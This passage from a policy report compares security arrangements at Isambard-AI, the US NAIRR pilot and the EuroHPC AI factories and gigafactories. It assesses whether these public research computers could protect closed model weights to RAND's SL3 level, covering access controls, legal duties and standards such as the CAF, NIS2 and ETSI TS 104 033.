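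Other features suit open research but would be dangerous for secrets. Every project has a public folder for sharing files, and BriCS warns that anything put there "even for a moment" is visible to all users. A job can also use just one of a node's four GPUs, which counts as a quarter of the node's time in the project's usage. Several jobs can therefore probably run on one node at once, with the operating system as the main barrier between them. BriCS does not say whether those jobs can belong to different projects. A team could presumably keep other jobs off its nodes by requesting all four GPUs on each.

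The 24-hour limit on jobs helps with security, and BriCS says it chose the limit partly to leave room for maintenance and updates. To fix a serious flaw, staff can stop new jobs from starting and have every node free within a day, without interrupting running jobs. That would be well within the seven days that RAND allows for critical updates at SL3, although BriCS does not say how quickly it installs them.

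It is unclear how far the work on separating users has come since 2024. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) includes a "multitenancy and isolation" layer in a diagram of the software behind the UK's AI supercomputers, but does not explain how that layer works on Isambard-AI.

### Classification and outside assessments

The UK government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Only OFFICIAL, the lowest tier, applies to Isambard-AI, because it is a national research resource, and the university's *Access Terms* forbid any work above that tier. They allow OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work, which is OFFICIAL work that needs extra care, if users apply adequate controls of their own. Under the terms, the facility "will not apply them automatically."

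The tiers are for government information, so they do not directly determine whether a company may put its trade secrets on the machine, but they do show what level of security the builders were aiming for. If the government ever classified a model's weights as SECRET, the current terms would bar them from Isambard-AI.

Alam and colleagues planned to have Isambard-AI independently assessed against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) and then to work towards ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The CAF comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* is meant for organisations that play a vital role in the country's daily life. It sets out the outcomes that good security should achieve, and an assessor judges whether an organisation has achieved each one. Some outcomes can also be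 judged partly achieved.

A CAF profile sets the result an organisation needs on each outcome. The UK Government has two profiles for its own bodies, and Bristol chose the baseline one. Officials developed both profiles by modelling the attacks most likely to harm a government organisation and working out which practices would stop those attacks. Only people with an account on a government website can see the profiles, so the public cannot check exactly what Bristol set out to meet.

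Bristol had some experience with the framework by July 2025. *NCSC CAF Experiences* (2025), a workshop listing from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), a public research funder, has "Isambard AI / NCC Group" as one of three entries. It does not show whether NCC Group had assessed the machine or was helping the team prepare. The next day's programme, in STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop Summer 2025* (2025), included an introduction to the framework and a discussion of self-assessments, so UK research computing as a whole was probably at an early stage with it.

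Neither a CAF result nor an ISO 27001 certificate for Isambard-AI appears to be public. Little can be inferred from the missing CAF result, because such results can easily stay private. For example, the UK Government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a sample write-up of an assessment against the baseline profile, is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The lack of a public ISO certificate is a slightly stronger hint that Bristol does not have one yet, since organisations usually advertise certification. EPCC, the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, for example, announced that it had passed its annual audit against the standard (EPCC, 2024).

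Passing these assessments would help, but it would not prove to a developer that the machine can protect closed weights. ISO 27001 certifies that an organisation manages its security risks systematically, within a scope it chooses. The baseline CAF profile addresses likely attacks on government bodies. Neither corresponds to a RAND security level or tests whether an approved researcher could copy two terabytes off the machine.

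### What the AI Security Institute changed

The institute shaped the design mainly through the rules attached to its work. According to Alam and colleagues, supporting its mission meant meeting regulatory requirements for access control and cybersecurity, including the CAF. Some uses also had to follow the government's classification policy. Designers of a machine only for universities might have adopted zero trust anyway, but they would have had less reason to aim for a standard the government uses for its own critical systems.

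The institute also affected how people log in, because its staff do not have university accounts and so could not use MyAccessID. For them and others without university accounts, such as suppliers, Bristol created an "identity provider of last resort", a set of accounts that the centre manages itself. According to BriCS's *Setup*, the institute's staff now log in with the institute's own credentials, much as academics use their university's.

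Williams and Alam listed the institute among the bodies that help manage access and capacity, alongside the government's allocation schemes and the shares of the university and the National Composites Centre. The architecture paper and the user documentation describe a different login for the institute's staff, but no separate nodes, storage or network. On the published evidence, the institute's presence raised the standard for everybody without creating a protected tier for its own work.

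The team had to do all this quickly. It began hiring in December 2023, and the first phase of Isambard-AI arrived at the end of March 2024. The work described in the paper took less than six months. In April 2024, Williams and Alam still listed incident response, staff training and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in with permission, as work in progress. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, the consultancy London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" in an official evaluation of the AI Research Resource. The speed helps explain why encryption and user separation were unfinished when the paper appeared.

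### AIRRPORT and the other UK machines

Bristol's design covers only the Isambard machines. Dawn, the AI Research Resource's first supercomputer at Cambridge, has 256 nodes with four Intel GPUs each. Salmon reports that it ranked 117th in the world in November 2026, while Isambard-AI ranked 15th. Alam describes a "thin federation" between the two sites, which share a way of identifying users and managing projects but run their own services. Cambridge could therefore use quite different controls inside its machines, and Alam's account of the federation does not cover them. The University of Cambridge's *SRCPS Information Security Policy* covers the university's Secure Research Computing Platform, a service for academic groups whose data comes with legal or contractual security requirements, so it is not evidence about Dawn.

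The AIRRPORT project joined the sites together. Its website, AIRRPortal, handles applications, awards and accounting for the whole AI Research Resource. In the process Alam describes, applicants supply information for compliance checks, and the body that allocates the time reviews it along with the scientific case. The owner of the computing capacity then approves the request, and the site that runs the machine does its own checks. The process leaves records that auditors can inspect, and the owner can order an audit at any time. By February 2026 the portal had handled around 900 projects and 2,000 users.

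After approval, the system creates accounts, storage and permissions automatically within seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. This saves researchers weeks of waiting, but a fraudulent approval could become a working account almost at once. The sites' own checks and access controls are the main protection against that. The university has also released key parts of the software as open source, including Clifton and the certificate authority, so outsiders can look for flaws.

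AIRRPORT also includes a planned process for third parties' sensitive data, which is close to what a deposit would need. The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data, would approve access and review it periodically. The site and the controller would exchange users' identity details. In a deposit, the AI developer could take the controller's role and decide which people may work with its model. In February 2026 Alam listed the compliance process for sensitive data as still in progress, along with a new AI data facility at Bristol.

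## How is NAIRR secured when it owns no computers?

Universities, national laboratories and companies own NAIRR's computers and run them under their own rules, so nobody controls all of NAIRR the way the Isambard team controls its machine, from the login page to the compute nodes. A researcher applies to NAIRR but logs in to a provider's system. NAIRR's designers wanted common security rules, but the pilot left security to the providers. The new Operations Center has to write security requirements but has little power to enforce them.

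### The two-zone plan

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 led to a task force of 12 experts, drawn equally from academia, government and private organisations. Security was among the last things the task force settled. It was still refining the requirements in October 2022, at its second-to-last meeting before the final report was due (White House, *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2022).

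The NAIRR Task Force's report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed an independent Operating Entity to link the providers without running all the hardware itself. The Operating Entity would set standards for how providers configure their security and recommend which providers to admit or drop. Federal agencies would pay the providers under contracts with common terms. An outside evaluator would review each provider, and one that kept falling short would lose its place in NAIRR.

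The Task Force wanted at least two zones, each with its own uniform rules for security and access:

- NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary research and teaching, where ease of use matters most. It would have a single login and borrow its practices from existing programmes such as ACCESS, which gives US researchers time on shared supercomputers.
- NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more secure enclaves, which are closed-off computing environments, all with the same controls. It would hold sensitive data such as health records, which US law protects under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It would also hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but that agencies must still protect.

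A specialised provider would run the secure zone, watch for attacks and check that every project followed the rules. Some data owners, especially federal agencies, require an Authorization to Operate, a senior official's formal decision that a system's risks are acceptable. The provider would have to obtain this authorization.

Under the Task Force's plan as written, a developer could have put a closed model in the secure zone and kept some control over who used it. For sensitive data that no federal regulation covers, the Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to set protections according to the data's value and risk. It also wanted data providers to control access to their data, and it suggested that companies could contribute models in exchange for computing time.

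However, health records and model weights need different protection. Approved medical researchers can often read the records inside an enclave, as long as they do not remove the records or try to identify patients. SL3 keeps model weights hidden even from authorised users, so an enclave built for health records would need an extra barrier between the researcher and the model.

The Task Force thought the first version of NAIRR would probably offer only open data, with the secure zone coming later, because systems for open data have far lower overheads and sensitive data raises legal questions that take time to settle. The Operating Entity was still supposed to publish security designs for both the open and secure zones within six months of its award.

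### The Five Safes applied to weights

The Task Force recommended guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with the Five Safes, a framework for deciding whether people may use sensitive data. The framework has five parts, and a weakness in one can undo the others. For example, careful vetting of researchers achieves little if anyone can copy results out unchecked. The table compares the Task Force's plan with what RAND's SL3 would add for closed weights.

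| Part | In the NAIRR plan | Needed for closed weights at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Reviewers approve each project and the people on it | A short list of people with access, because RAND caps the number |
| Safe people | Users sign security agreements, complete training and accept monitoring | Background checks, repeated every six months |
| Safe settings | A central platform manages the security of the working environment | Machines that serve no other organisation |
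| Safe data | Safeguards against theft, privacy breaches and re-identification of individuals | Users can run the model but not read its weights |
| Safe outputs | Contracts, technical controls and checks on exports | A cap on the volume of output wherever researchers run their own code |

Output checks would probably change the most. Someone checking health study results knows what to look for, such as a table with a row that describes only two patients. A file of activations is much harder to check, because a list of 16,000 numbers might be the pattern that marks false statements or a disguised piece of the weights, and the two can look the same. A host would therefore have to rely more on output caps and pre-approved code.

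Safe settings pose a different problem, because the plan assumed a central platform for managing security, whereas each NAIRR provider has its own platform.

### What the pilot built

NSF launched the pilot on existing computers a year after the plan appeared. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 27 of the first projects went to NSF-funded systems and eight to Department of Energy systems, including the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

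The pilot had four focus areas, according to the University of Arizona HPC's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025). NSF led one, NAIRR Open. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, led another, NAIRR Secure. A focus area is a programme of work, so the computers in one do not necessarily follow the same rules, even though these two names nearly match those of the Task Force's two zones.

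NAIRR Secure was set up partly to find out what a secure zone would need. Columbia University Information Technology's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the two agencies would collect examples of enclaves, secure computers and privacy-preserving tools, study how these could work with the open part of NAIRR, and then develop requirements for a future NAIRR Secure. The Task Force had wanted common controls before the secure zone opened, whereas the pilot began with separate secure resources in order to learn the requirements from them. That is a sensible way to run a pilot, but it means that "NAIRR Secure" does not yet guarantee any particular level of protection.

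The number of projects that have used NAIRR Secure is unclear. The closest figure is from April 2025, when Katie Antypas directed the NSF office responsible for research computing. Her *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) counted more than 20 funded projects and pilots, but that total also covers demonstration projects, classroom work, workshops and contributions of datasets. NAIRR Secure was probably a small part of that total. The NAIRR pilot as a whole had approved 350 projects by then. NSF's summary after two years gives totals for NAIRR but none for the secure part. In December 2025, Oak Ridge had two projects with protected health data on its Frontier supercomputer, under its CITADEL security framework, but OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) does not link either of them to NAIRR.

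The small numbers do not seem to reflect a lack of interest. Antypas listed demand for secure AI resources among the lessons of the pilot's first year. OpenMined, a pilot partner that works on privacy-preserving research, reports in *Two Years In* that the overwhelming majority of the proposals it receives involve healthcare data. In 2026 NSF still described NAIRR Secure as an area for secure, privacy-preserving research under NIH and the Department of Energy. If health researchers remain the main users, the two agencies will naturally design NAIRR Secure around them, and someone would have to argue specifically for accommodating model weights.

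### How a project reaches a computer

A NAIRR applicant does not fully control where the project will run. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) described the process in slides for applicants:

1. The researcher submits a proposal of no more than three pages, at any time.
2. At least two reviewers read it, in a round that takes place about once a month.
3. A committee with representatives from every resource provider matches successful proposals to computers. It may change the amount of computing time or send the project to a different provider.
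4. The researcher hears the result within three months of applying.
5. The chosen provider then sets the researcher up on its own system, which takes one to three weeks.

This works well when any suitable computer will do. If the researcher studying false statements asks for one university's GPUs and that machine is full, the committee can find another. But the two machines may have different security, so moving a project to find spare capacity can also change how well it is protected. A deposited model would have to stay with one provider, so the committee could not move projects that needed it.

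The matching committee could also be a problem for a developer if its competitors sit on it. Antypas's slides list Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry and non-profit partners, and any of their representatives on the committee could read a proposal to study a competitor's unreleased model. Under the instructions for the NAIRR Pilot's first call, applicants had to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites would read the requests. The Pilot does let applicants who want only government-funded resources ask to be invisible to non-government partners. That option would be open to a project that runs the model on a university or national laboratory machine, but not to one that uses a commercial cloud.

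NAIRR's rules on openness would need exceptions too. According to Columbia University Information Technology, all project results must be open and publishable, and teams should make everything they produce public as far as possible. A team studying a closed model could probably publish the pattern that marks false statements, but it could not publish a fine-tuned copy of the model, even though the project would have produced both. The words "as far as possible" leave room for an exception, but a developer would want one in writing before depositing anything.

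The pilot's website publishes the names of lead researchers and summaries of their projects. This is good practice for a public programme, but if the programme held a closed model, an attacker could use the list to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. Most projects should also finish within 12 months, so new people would get access to the model every year. If a host filled all 100 places that RAND allows for running code on the weights and replaced everyone each year, 500 people would have had access after five years.

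### An Operations Center without the hardware

In September 2025, NSF invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center, a more permanent organisation intended to take over from the pilot. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the solicitation, required the winner to establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" that interact with NAIRR, while emphasising openness, reciprocity and transparency. The winner would also build safeguards and access controls into the new NAIRR portal, and its leaders needed experience in cybersecurity and research security.

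But the centre gets no money to buy or run the main computers, and it does not run the competitions that choose and fund them. It can operate supporting services such as the portal. It therefore has less power than the Operating Entity in the Task Force's plan, which would have set security configurations under contracts with common terms and could have recommended dropping a provider. If a university cluster ignored the centre's requirements, the centre could complain to NSF or perhaps stop listing the cluster on the portal, but it could not make the university spend money on security.

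NSF and other agencies do have that power over the public providers because they fund them, and could write the centre's requirements into future awards. Companies are harder to bind because they contribute to the pilot voluntarily and can leave if the requirements become too expensive. Their departure would be a real loss to the pilot. According to Antypas, 172 projects had used industry resources by the end of March 2025 and 266 had used government agencies' resources, with some using both.

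The solicitation also gave applicants little reason to prioritise security. NSF limited the main project description to 20 pages and prescribed its headings, none of which was about security. The six extra criteria for judging proposals covered goals, leadership, roles, organisation, budget and milestones. Applicants could discuss security under any of these, and the leadership requirement probably encouraged some to, but none had to submit a security plan.

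The same is true of the milestones after the award:

| Time after the award | What the centre must deliver |
|---|---|
| 3 months | A project plan covering operations, providers and users, communications, and the portal |
| 6 months | A plan for measuring NAIRR's results |
| 12 months | The new website, and a plan for taking over allocations and user support |
| 24 months | The completed transition from the pilot, followed by a review by NSF |

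Security requirements could appear in the operations plan due after three months. NSF can also revise the milestones, and its standard terms for cooperative agreements, which the award incorporates, may contain security duties. The centre delivers the project plan to NSF, but the solicitation does not require it to publish the plan. The Task Force's proposal would have let outsiders read the security designs for both zones.

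The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, and announced it on 1 September 2026. If the deadline was counted from that day, the project plan was due in early December 2026. Both centres have long run shared computers for researchers across the country. Bruch names five leaders, with titles covering areas such as user services, computing interfaces and infrastructure. None has security in their title, although some may well have worked on it. The Texas centre will build the portal from software it already uses for its own systems.

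The $35 million award averages $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted $70 million for the Operating Entity's first year and $60 million for each year after that, so the centre will receive about a ninth of the planned amount over the same period. This comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because separately funded pilot teams will keep handling allocations and user support at first. If each of the two dozen security staff that RAND recommends for SL3 cost $200,000 a year including overheads, they would still take up about two thirds of the centre's budget. Whichever provider held the weights would have to pay for its own security team.

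### Security differs between providers

According to the NAIRR pilot's FAQ, providers implement privacy and security "on a per-resource basis", so the protections may differ from one provider to another. The Operations Center may eventually set a minimum standard for all of them. Until it does, and providers adopt it, whether NAIRR is secure enough for closed weights depends on which provider hosts them.

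The two most common kinds of provider, university supercomputing centres and commercial clouds, usually protect data quite differently. Individual providers also vary, so a developer would need to check each point with the provider it was considering.

A typical university cluster runs on bare metal with shared storage, and the centre's staff choose the security settings and install the updates. A small research team benefits from their work without needing security expertise, but can do little to strengthen the system. If the researcher studying false statements wanted to block all outgoing connections from their nodes, they would probably have to persuade the centre to do it.

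On a commercial cloud, the same researcher would normally get virtual machines, separate storage and a private network. They could hold their own encryption keys, block outgoing traffic and choose which actions to log. The cloud company protects the buildings, the hardware and the hypervisor, but the customer is responsible for most of the rest. One wrong setting can expose a storage folder to the internet, and the company may not notice, because many customers publish files that way on purpose.

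For closed weights, a commercial cloud probably starts closer to SL3 than a university centre does, because it already separates its customers and may offer the kind of dedicated network that RAND accepts. But ordinary cloud time donated to NAIRR may not include a dedicated network or the staff to run it. Hosting on a commercial cloud would also weaken the argument for independence, especially if the cloud company develops competing models. A university centre is more independent but would have to build more to reach SL3.

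Secure enclaves can differ a lot between providers. Internet2's *Secure Research Environments Series Design Phase Designing the Enclave*, guidance from a US university networking consortium, describes several designs, from virtual desktops to secure supercomputing clusters. Each needs a clear boundary, a way to handle data leaving it, and controls on identity, logging and the network. Its designers must also decide which protections to inherit from the underlying campus or cloud. An enclave that inherits a campus's login system also inherits that system's weaknesses, so a developer would have to examine the systems beneath the enclave as well as the enclave itself.

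A developer could take advantage of this variation by depositing its model with the best-protected provider. A break-in at the worst-protected one would not normally expose the weights, because the two run separate systems. But the Task Force wanted single sign-on for the open zone, and a stolen account that worked everywhere would let an attacker move from a teaching cluster to a more sensitive system. A provider holding closed weights should therefore run its own identity checks for access to the model, even if researchers apply through the NAIRR portal.

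NAIRR is also likely to become more varied. NSF says the Operations Center will coordinate with its new programme for state and regional AI hubs, and the Task Force envisaged at least 18 resource providers once NAIRR was fully running. A minimum security standard that all of them could afford would have to be fairly modest. It could improve security for ordinary research, but a developer would still have to negotiate the protection of its weights with an individual provider.

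## How are the EuroHPC AI factories secured?

EuroHPC JU has more influence over its computers than NAIRR's Operations Center has over NAIRR's, because it owns or part-owns the supercomputers it buys. But national centres run the machines, each with its own login procedure and user rules. A developer would therefore have to examine the AI factories one centre at a time, much as it would NAIRR's providers, although EU law gives the hosting entities some common security duties.

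### What EU law asks of a host

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) requires EuroHPC JU to sign a hosting agreement with a centre before it starts buying a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's share of the computing time, which is at most half on the largest machines, and the countries that fund the rest allocate theirs. A closed model hosted on one of these machines would therefore share it with users whom EuroHPC JU had never reviewed.

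Security plays a small part in choosing the host. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating countries, applies six main criteria, such as cost and experience with similar systems. One covers the quality of the centre's buildings and IT, including their security and network connections.

The hosting agreement must require the centre to give users access while keeping the supercomputer secure. The centre must also protect personal data, private communications, trade secrets and anything else that professional secrecy covers. The duty to protect trade secrets matters most for a deposit of model weights, because unreleased weights would probably count as a trade secret. EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that chose a careless host might weaken its legal position.

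The regulation leaves the technical content of these duties to each agreement. Its article on hosting agreements specifies no security standard and no class of attacker that the centre should be able to stop. It requires an audit procedure and a yearly report, but these cover running costs and the use of computing time. According to the preamble, EuroHPC's largest supercomputers should be functionally separate from the host's national systems, and physically separate as far as possible, so that the host can calculate their running costs. This separation may also help security, but a centre could track the costs of two machines separately even if they shared a login system.

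EU law governs the agreement, and the host country's law fills the gaps. Two centres with identical contracts could therefore have somewhat different duties.

A rule on equal treatment could hinder the creation of a protected tier. Users in the same category must receive the same security and quality of service, so a centre could not give one project better protection than others in its category. The Governing Board can set special access conditions for particular types of users or applications, and it would probably have to use this power to create a category for research on closed models.

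The regulation makes an exception for "industrial-grade" supercomputers, which EuroHPC JU buys together with private partners. Their security must meet industrial requirements, and the preamble mentions confidentiality and the protection of data and intellectual property. An industrial-grade system can be a partition of an existing EuroHPC supercomputer, so EU law already allows a better-protected section of a public machine. However, "industrial requirements" could mean almost any security level from SL1 to SL4.

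Later changes to the law have focused on capacity. The 2024 amendment (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) let EuroHPC JU appoint an existing host as an AI factory if its supercomputer had enough computing power to train large models. An AI factory can therefore be an older machine with the security it already had. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) also lets countries ask EuroHPC JU to connect their own national facilities to the network. To qualify, a facility must perform at least as well as an established EuroHPC supercomputer, but the regulation sets no matching condition for security.

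The 2026 amendment also deleted a phrase directing EuroHPC to focus its supercomputers on civilian applications. If more defence research moves onto these machines, the centres will have a stronger reason to invest in security. The centres may also attract more capable attackers, which would put anything else stored there at greater risk.

### Whether NIS2 applies

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, adopted in 2022. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors to manage their cyber risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Each member state writes these duties into its own law.

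Whether the NIS2 directive binds a hosting entity depends on the entity's type and country. The directive covers cloud providers, data centre services, parts of public administration and research organisations. But it defines a research organisation as one that mainly does applied research for commercial use, and it excludes educational institutions unless a member state adds them. University computing centres could therefore be exempt in one country but have to comply in another.

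Whether NIS2 applies to a centre could also depend on the services it offers. A centre that only runs scientists' jobs from a queue does not look much like a cloud provider, but it would look much more like one if it became an AI factory and started renting companies computing power on demand. Some centres may therefore come under NIS2 because of their new services, even if their older supercomputers have not changed.

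NIS2 would give a developer some assurance that the host has working procedures for incidents, backups, suppliers and access control. Like an ISO 27001 certificate, it would not show that the host can protect closed weights. The directive requires measures proportionate to the risk, which at a research centre is normally lost data or weeks of downtime.

### How three centres control access

Cineca, which runs the EuroHPC supercomputer Leonardo in Bologna, requires two-factor authentication for every account on its systems. According to Cineca's *Access to the Systems*, the user runs a small program that requests an SSH certificate and opens a login page in the browser. Isambard-AI's users follow a similar process with Clifton.

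Vega, in the Slovenian city of Maribor, has a more manual procedure. HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* and HPC Vega's *Login information* describe the main steps for a researcher with time from EuroHPC JU:

1. The support team emails the researcher after the proposal has passed its technical review.
2. The researcher sends back a data protection form and an SSH public key.
3. Staff copy the key onto Vega's identity server, which EuroHPC users cannot access themselves.
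4. The researcher sets up two-factor authentication by following instructions that also arrive by email.
5. The researcher can then log in from any network.

Researchers change keys by emailing a new public key to the support team. Emailing a public key is harmless in itself, but staff need to know who sent it, because an attacker who had taken over a researcher's mailbox could send their own key. Two-factor authentication should still keep the attacker out, unless access to the mailbox is enough to reset it. Staff could verify the request by phoning the researcher before replacing the key, but the published procedure does not mention doing so.

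People who use Slovenia's national share of Vega register differently. HPC Vega's *Summary* explains that they upload keys through their own accounts on the identity server. Vega therefore has two registration routes, one for EU computing time and one for national time, and a developer would need to check both.

When a project ends, Vega gives users a month's notice and then up to another month to copy their data off the system, during which they cannot run jobs. This suits ordinary research, where a climate scientist may have years of simulations to move. If a project used a deposited closed model, the host would want to end access on the last day and release only results that someone had reviewed.

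The TGCC, a computing centre near Paris, controls access more by where the user connects from. It belongs to CEA, the French atomic energy commission, and is the site for Alice Recoque, EuroHPC's second exascale supercomputer. CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) requires users to work only on equipment their employer provides and to connect through the employer's network or another route the TGCC has authorised. The centre accepts connections only from the internet address the user declared when applying for the account.

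This rule stops some attacks that Vega's procedure has to stop in other ways. It would block someone in another country who tried to log in with a stolen password, because their address would not be permitted. A coding agent running on a commercial cloud would probably be blocked for the same reason, even if a researcher had given it a valid login. But the rule does little against malicious software on the researcher's office computer, which has a permitted address and belongs to the right employer. CEA's policy does not mention two-factor authentication, which would help against the use of stolen passwords from within the permitted network. A host of closed weights could reasonably require both a permitted address and two-factor authentication.

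CEA also logs users' internet access and exchanged data, and its monitoring systems can record the volume and type of files that users store or send. This could help detect a theft of weights, but the policy sets no limit on outgoing data and gives no timeframe for reviewing the logs.

Under the policy, administrators have access to all information that users store on the TGCC's systems or send through them, and are bound by a strict duty of confidentiality. Most research centres probably have similar arrangements, though few state them so openly. At SL3, however, RAND wants nobody to have standing access to the weights. A duty of confidentiality is a legal deterrent and cannot prevent an administrator from copying the weights off the system.

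The French text, which takes precedence over the English one, adds that CEA's military applications division operates the TGCC. This division designs France's nuclear warheads, so it has experience protecting secrets that matter to foreign states, but it does not necessarily protect the TGCC to the same standard. The policy makes users responsible for ensuring that their data is not too sensitive for the site.

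The clause on the Cloud Act may also matter to an American developer. This US law can compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. If US authorities demand data from CEA, it promises to inform the user and the user's organisation, and to take legal action within 14 days to prevent the transfer of personal data. It will not hand over personal data without an enforceable decision by a French court. Model weights are not normally personal data, so CEA would tell the developer about a demand for them but has not promised to contest it in court.

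Login guides and user policies omit much of what a developer would need to know, such as how a centre separates two users' jobs and whether a running job can send data to the internet. Bristol's architecture paper covers at least some of these points. For a EuroHPC centre, the developer would probably have to ask for the internal security documents under a confidentiality agreement.

EuroHPC may make logins more uniform. HPC Vega now mentions the EuroHPC Federation Platform, which gives users one way to access and manage computing resources at several European centres. A shared platform could raise identity checks at every centre to a good standard, but it would also make a stolen account more valuable, as a single login would at NAIRR.

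### Companies and cloud services

The AI factories bring more companies onto machines that previously served mostly scientists. The Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation already allowed commercial services to use up to 20% of the EU's computing time on each supercomputer, and the 2024 amendment added a route for AI start-ups. These companies have their own trade secrets, so the centres have a commercial reason to improve separation between users, which would also help protect a deposited model.

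Cloud-style services also create new risks. A batch job ends after some hours, but a company that offers a chatbot from an AI factory needs a service that stays online and accepts requests from the internet. The centre then has to protect this permanent entry point as well as its login nodes. Cloud services often use containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Containers on the same node normally share an operating system, so they separate users less strongly than virtual machines do.

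Data labs, which gather and prepare datasets for training AI, are meant to let approved users read and combine data. To host a closed model in one, a centre would first have to add a barrier between users and the weights, as it would with an enclave for health records.

### What the gigafactories must provide

The EU's next step is the AI gigafactory, a much larger facility that private consortia will build and run. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks four medium-sized and three large ones. The medium-sized ones must eventually have the computing power of at least 75,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, about three times that of JUPITER, and the large ones at least 100,000. EuroHPC JU and the participating countries will buy computing time from them. As customers, they will depend on the contract to get the security they want.

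This EuroHPC JU call contains far more about security than the 2021 regulation does, but most of it concerns sovereignty, meaning that Europe should control the facility and foreign governments should not be able to demand its data.

| Subject | What the bidder must provide | When EuroHPC JU assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Sites in EU member states | Eligibility |
| Control | A lead organisation under the control of EU owners | Eligibility |
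| Operation | Critical services run within the EU by the host's or lead organisation's own qualified staff | Scoring of bids |
| Data | Operational data, metadata and logs kept in the EU under a member state's law | Scoring of bids |
| Users | Screening of access requests for the whole facility | Scoring of bids |
| Sensitive work | NIS2 alignment and robust physical security | Scoring of bids |

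The sovereignty rules address a real threat to model weights, since a court order can compel access to a system even if hackers can't break into it. The rules do less to prevent theft, because an employee could still sell a copy of the model even if a gigafactory kept every log in Europe and used only its own staff.

The rule on sensitive work comes closest to a protected tier. A gigafactory that handles work such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure must add stronger security measures, including full alignment with NIS2 and any relevant industry or national rules. This obligation is contractual, so it applies whether or not the directive itself covers the operator. The rule's examples do not include closed AI models, but it also mentions dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, so a developer could argue that it covers a model with dangerous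 capabilities. These requirements do not cover formally classified information, so a gigafactory need not be able to hold it.

The sovereignty conditions need not apply to services that a large commercial customer, such as a global cloud company, runs in a rented part of a gigafactory. The customer is responsible for governing the data in its own partition, while the gigafactory must prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the shared infrastructure. An American AI developer could conceivably use this exception to rent a partition and apply its own security. That might reassure the developer, but it would then be hosting its own model in a European building, and the arrangement would lose much of the independence that makes a deposit attractive.

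The duty to screen final users has no such exception. EuroHPC JU says it covers the entire facility, including any capacity that a cloud company resells. A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the countries paying for the gigafactory, must also approve agreements with non-EU organisations that might raise concerns about the EU's security or autonomy. The Council of the European Union put that power into the 2026 regulation, so a consortium cannot remove it by negotiation. An agreement with a US developer could well need this approval.

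The gigafactories may hold commercial models in any case. The call divides their services into three layers:

- **Layer 1** gives expert users managed access to bare metal.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made software for developing and training models.
- **Layer 3** offers finished AI services, including models that the gigafactory already hosts, which may be open-source or commercial.

Half of the computing time that the public authorities initially buy at the medium-sized gigafactories will be for Layer 3. European public facilities could therefore soon be running commercial models for government offices and small companies. That would be a useful precedent for a deposit, but those customers need only the model's answers. The researcher studying false statements would need to read and change activations, which an ordinary Layer 3 service is unlikely to allow. The call's description of Layer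 3 mentions guardrails and tools for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act but sets no level of protection for the hosted models' weights.

The first gigafactory may well not open until 2028. Bids for the large gigafactories were due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU has extended the deadline for the medium-sized ones to 4 February 2027. After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to start operating. But user separation, encryption between chips and shielded rooms are much easier to include in a building that does not exist yet.

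### ETSI's standard for AI computing platforms

A more detailed security baseline does now exist. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), known as TS 104 033, in May. It is for designers of platforms that train or run AI models in data centres or on smaller computers closer to the user. Some of its provisions are requirements and others are only recommendations:

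| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Users on shared equipment | No user organisation can reach another's content or its share of an AI chip | Isolation in hardware; each organisation manages its own encryption keys |
| Administrators | No remote login with root powers | Detection of unusual activity on privileged accounts |
| Models | Confidentiality in storage and in transit; isolated environments for processing | A check that nobody has altered the model before it runs; a protected link between processor and AI chip |
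| Network | Data travels only to and from identified and authorised parties | Detection and control of abnormal traffic |
| Logs | Records of events involving models and datasets, closed to unauthorised people | Records that nobody can change afterwards |

These provisions address several weaknesses of shared supercomputers. A centre that met the requirements would have settled how it handles encryption and separates users, both of which Bristol's designers had left unfinished in 2024. ETSI also recommends support for tying decryption to a particular AI chip. If a developer encrypted its model this way, a thief who copied the file from shared storage could not use it on another machine.

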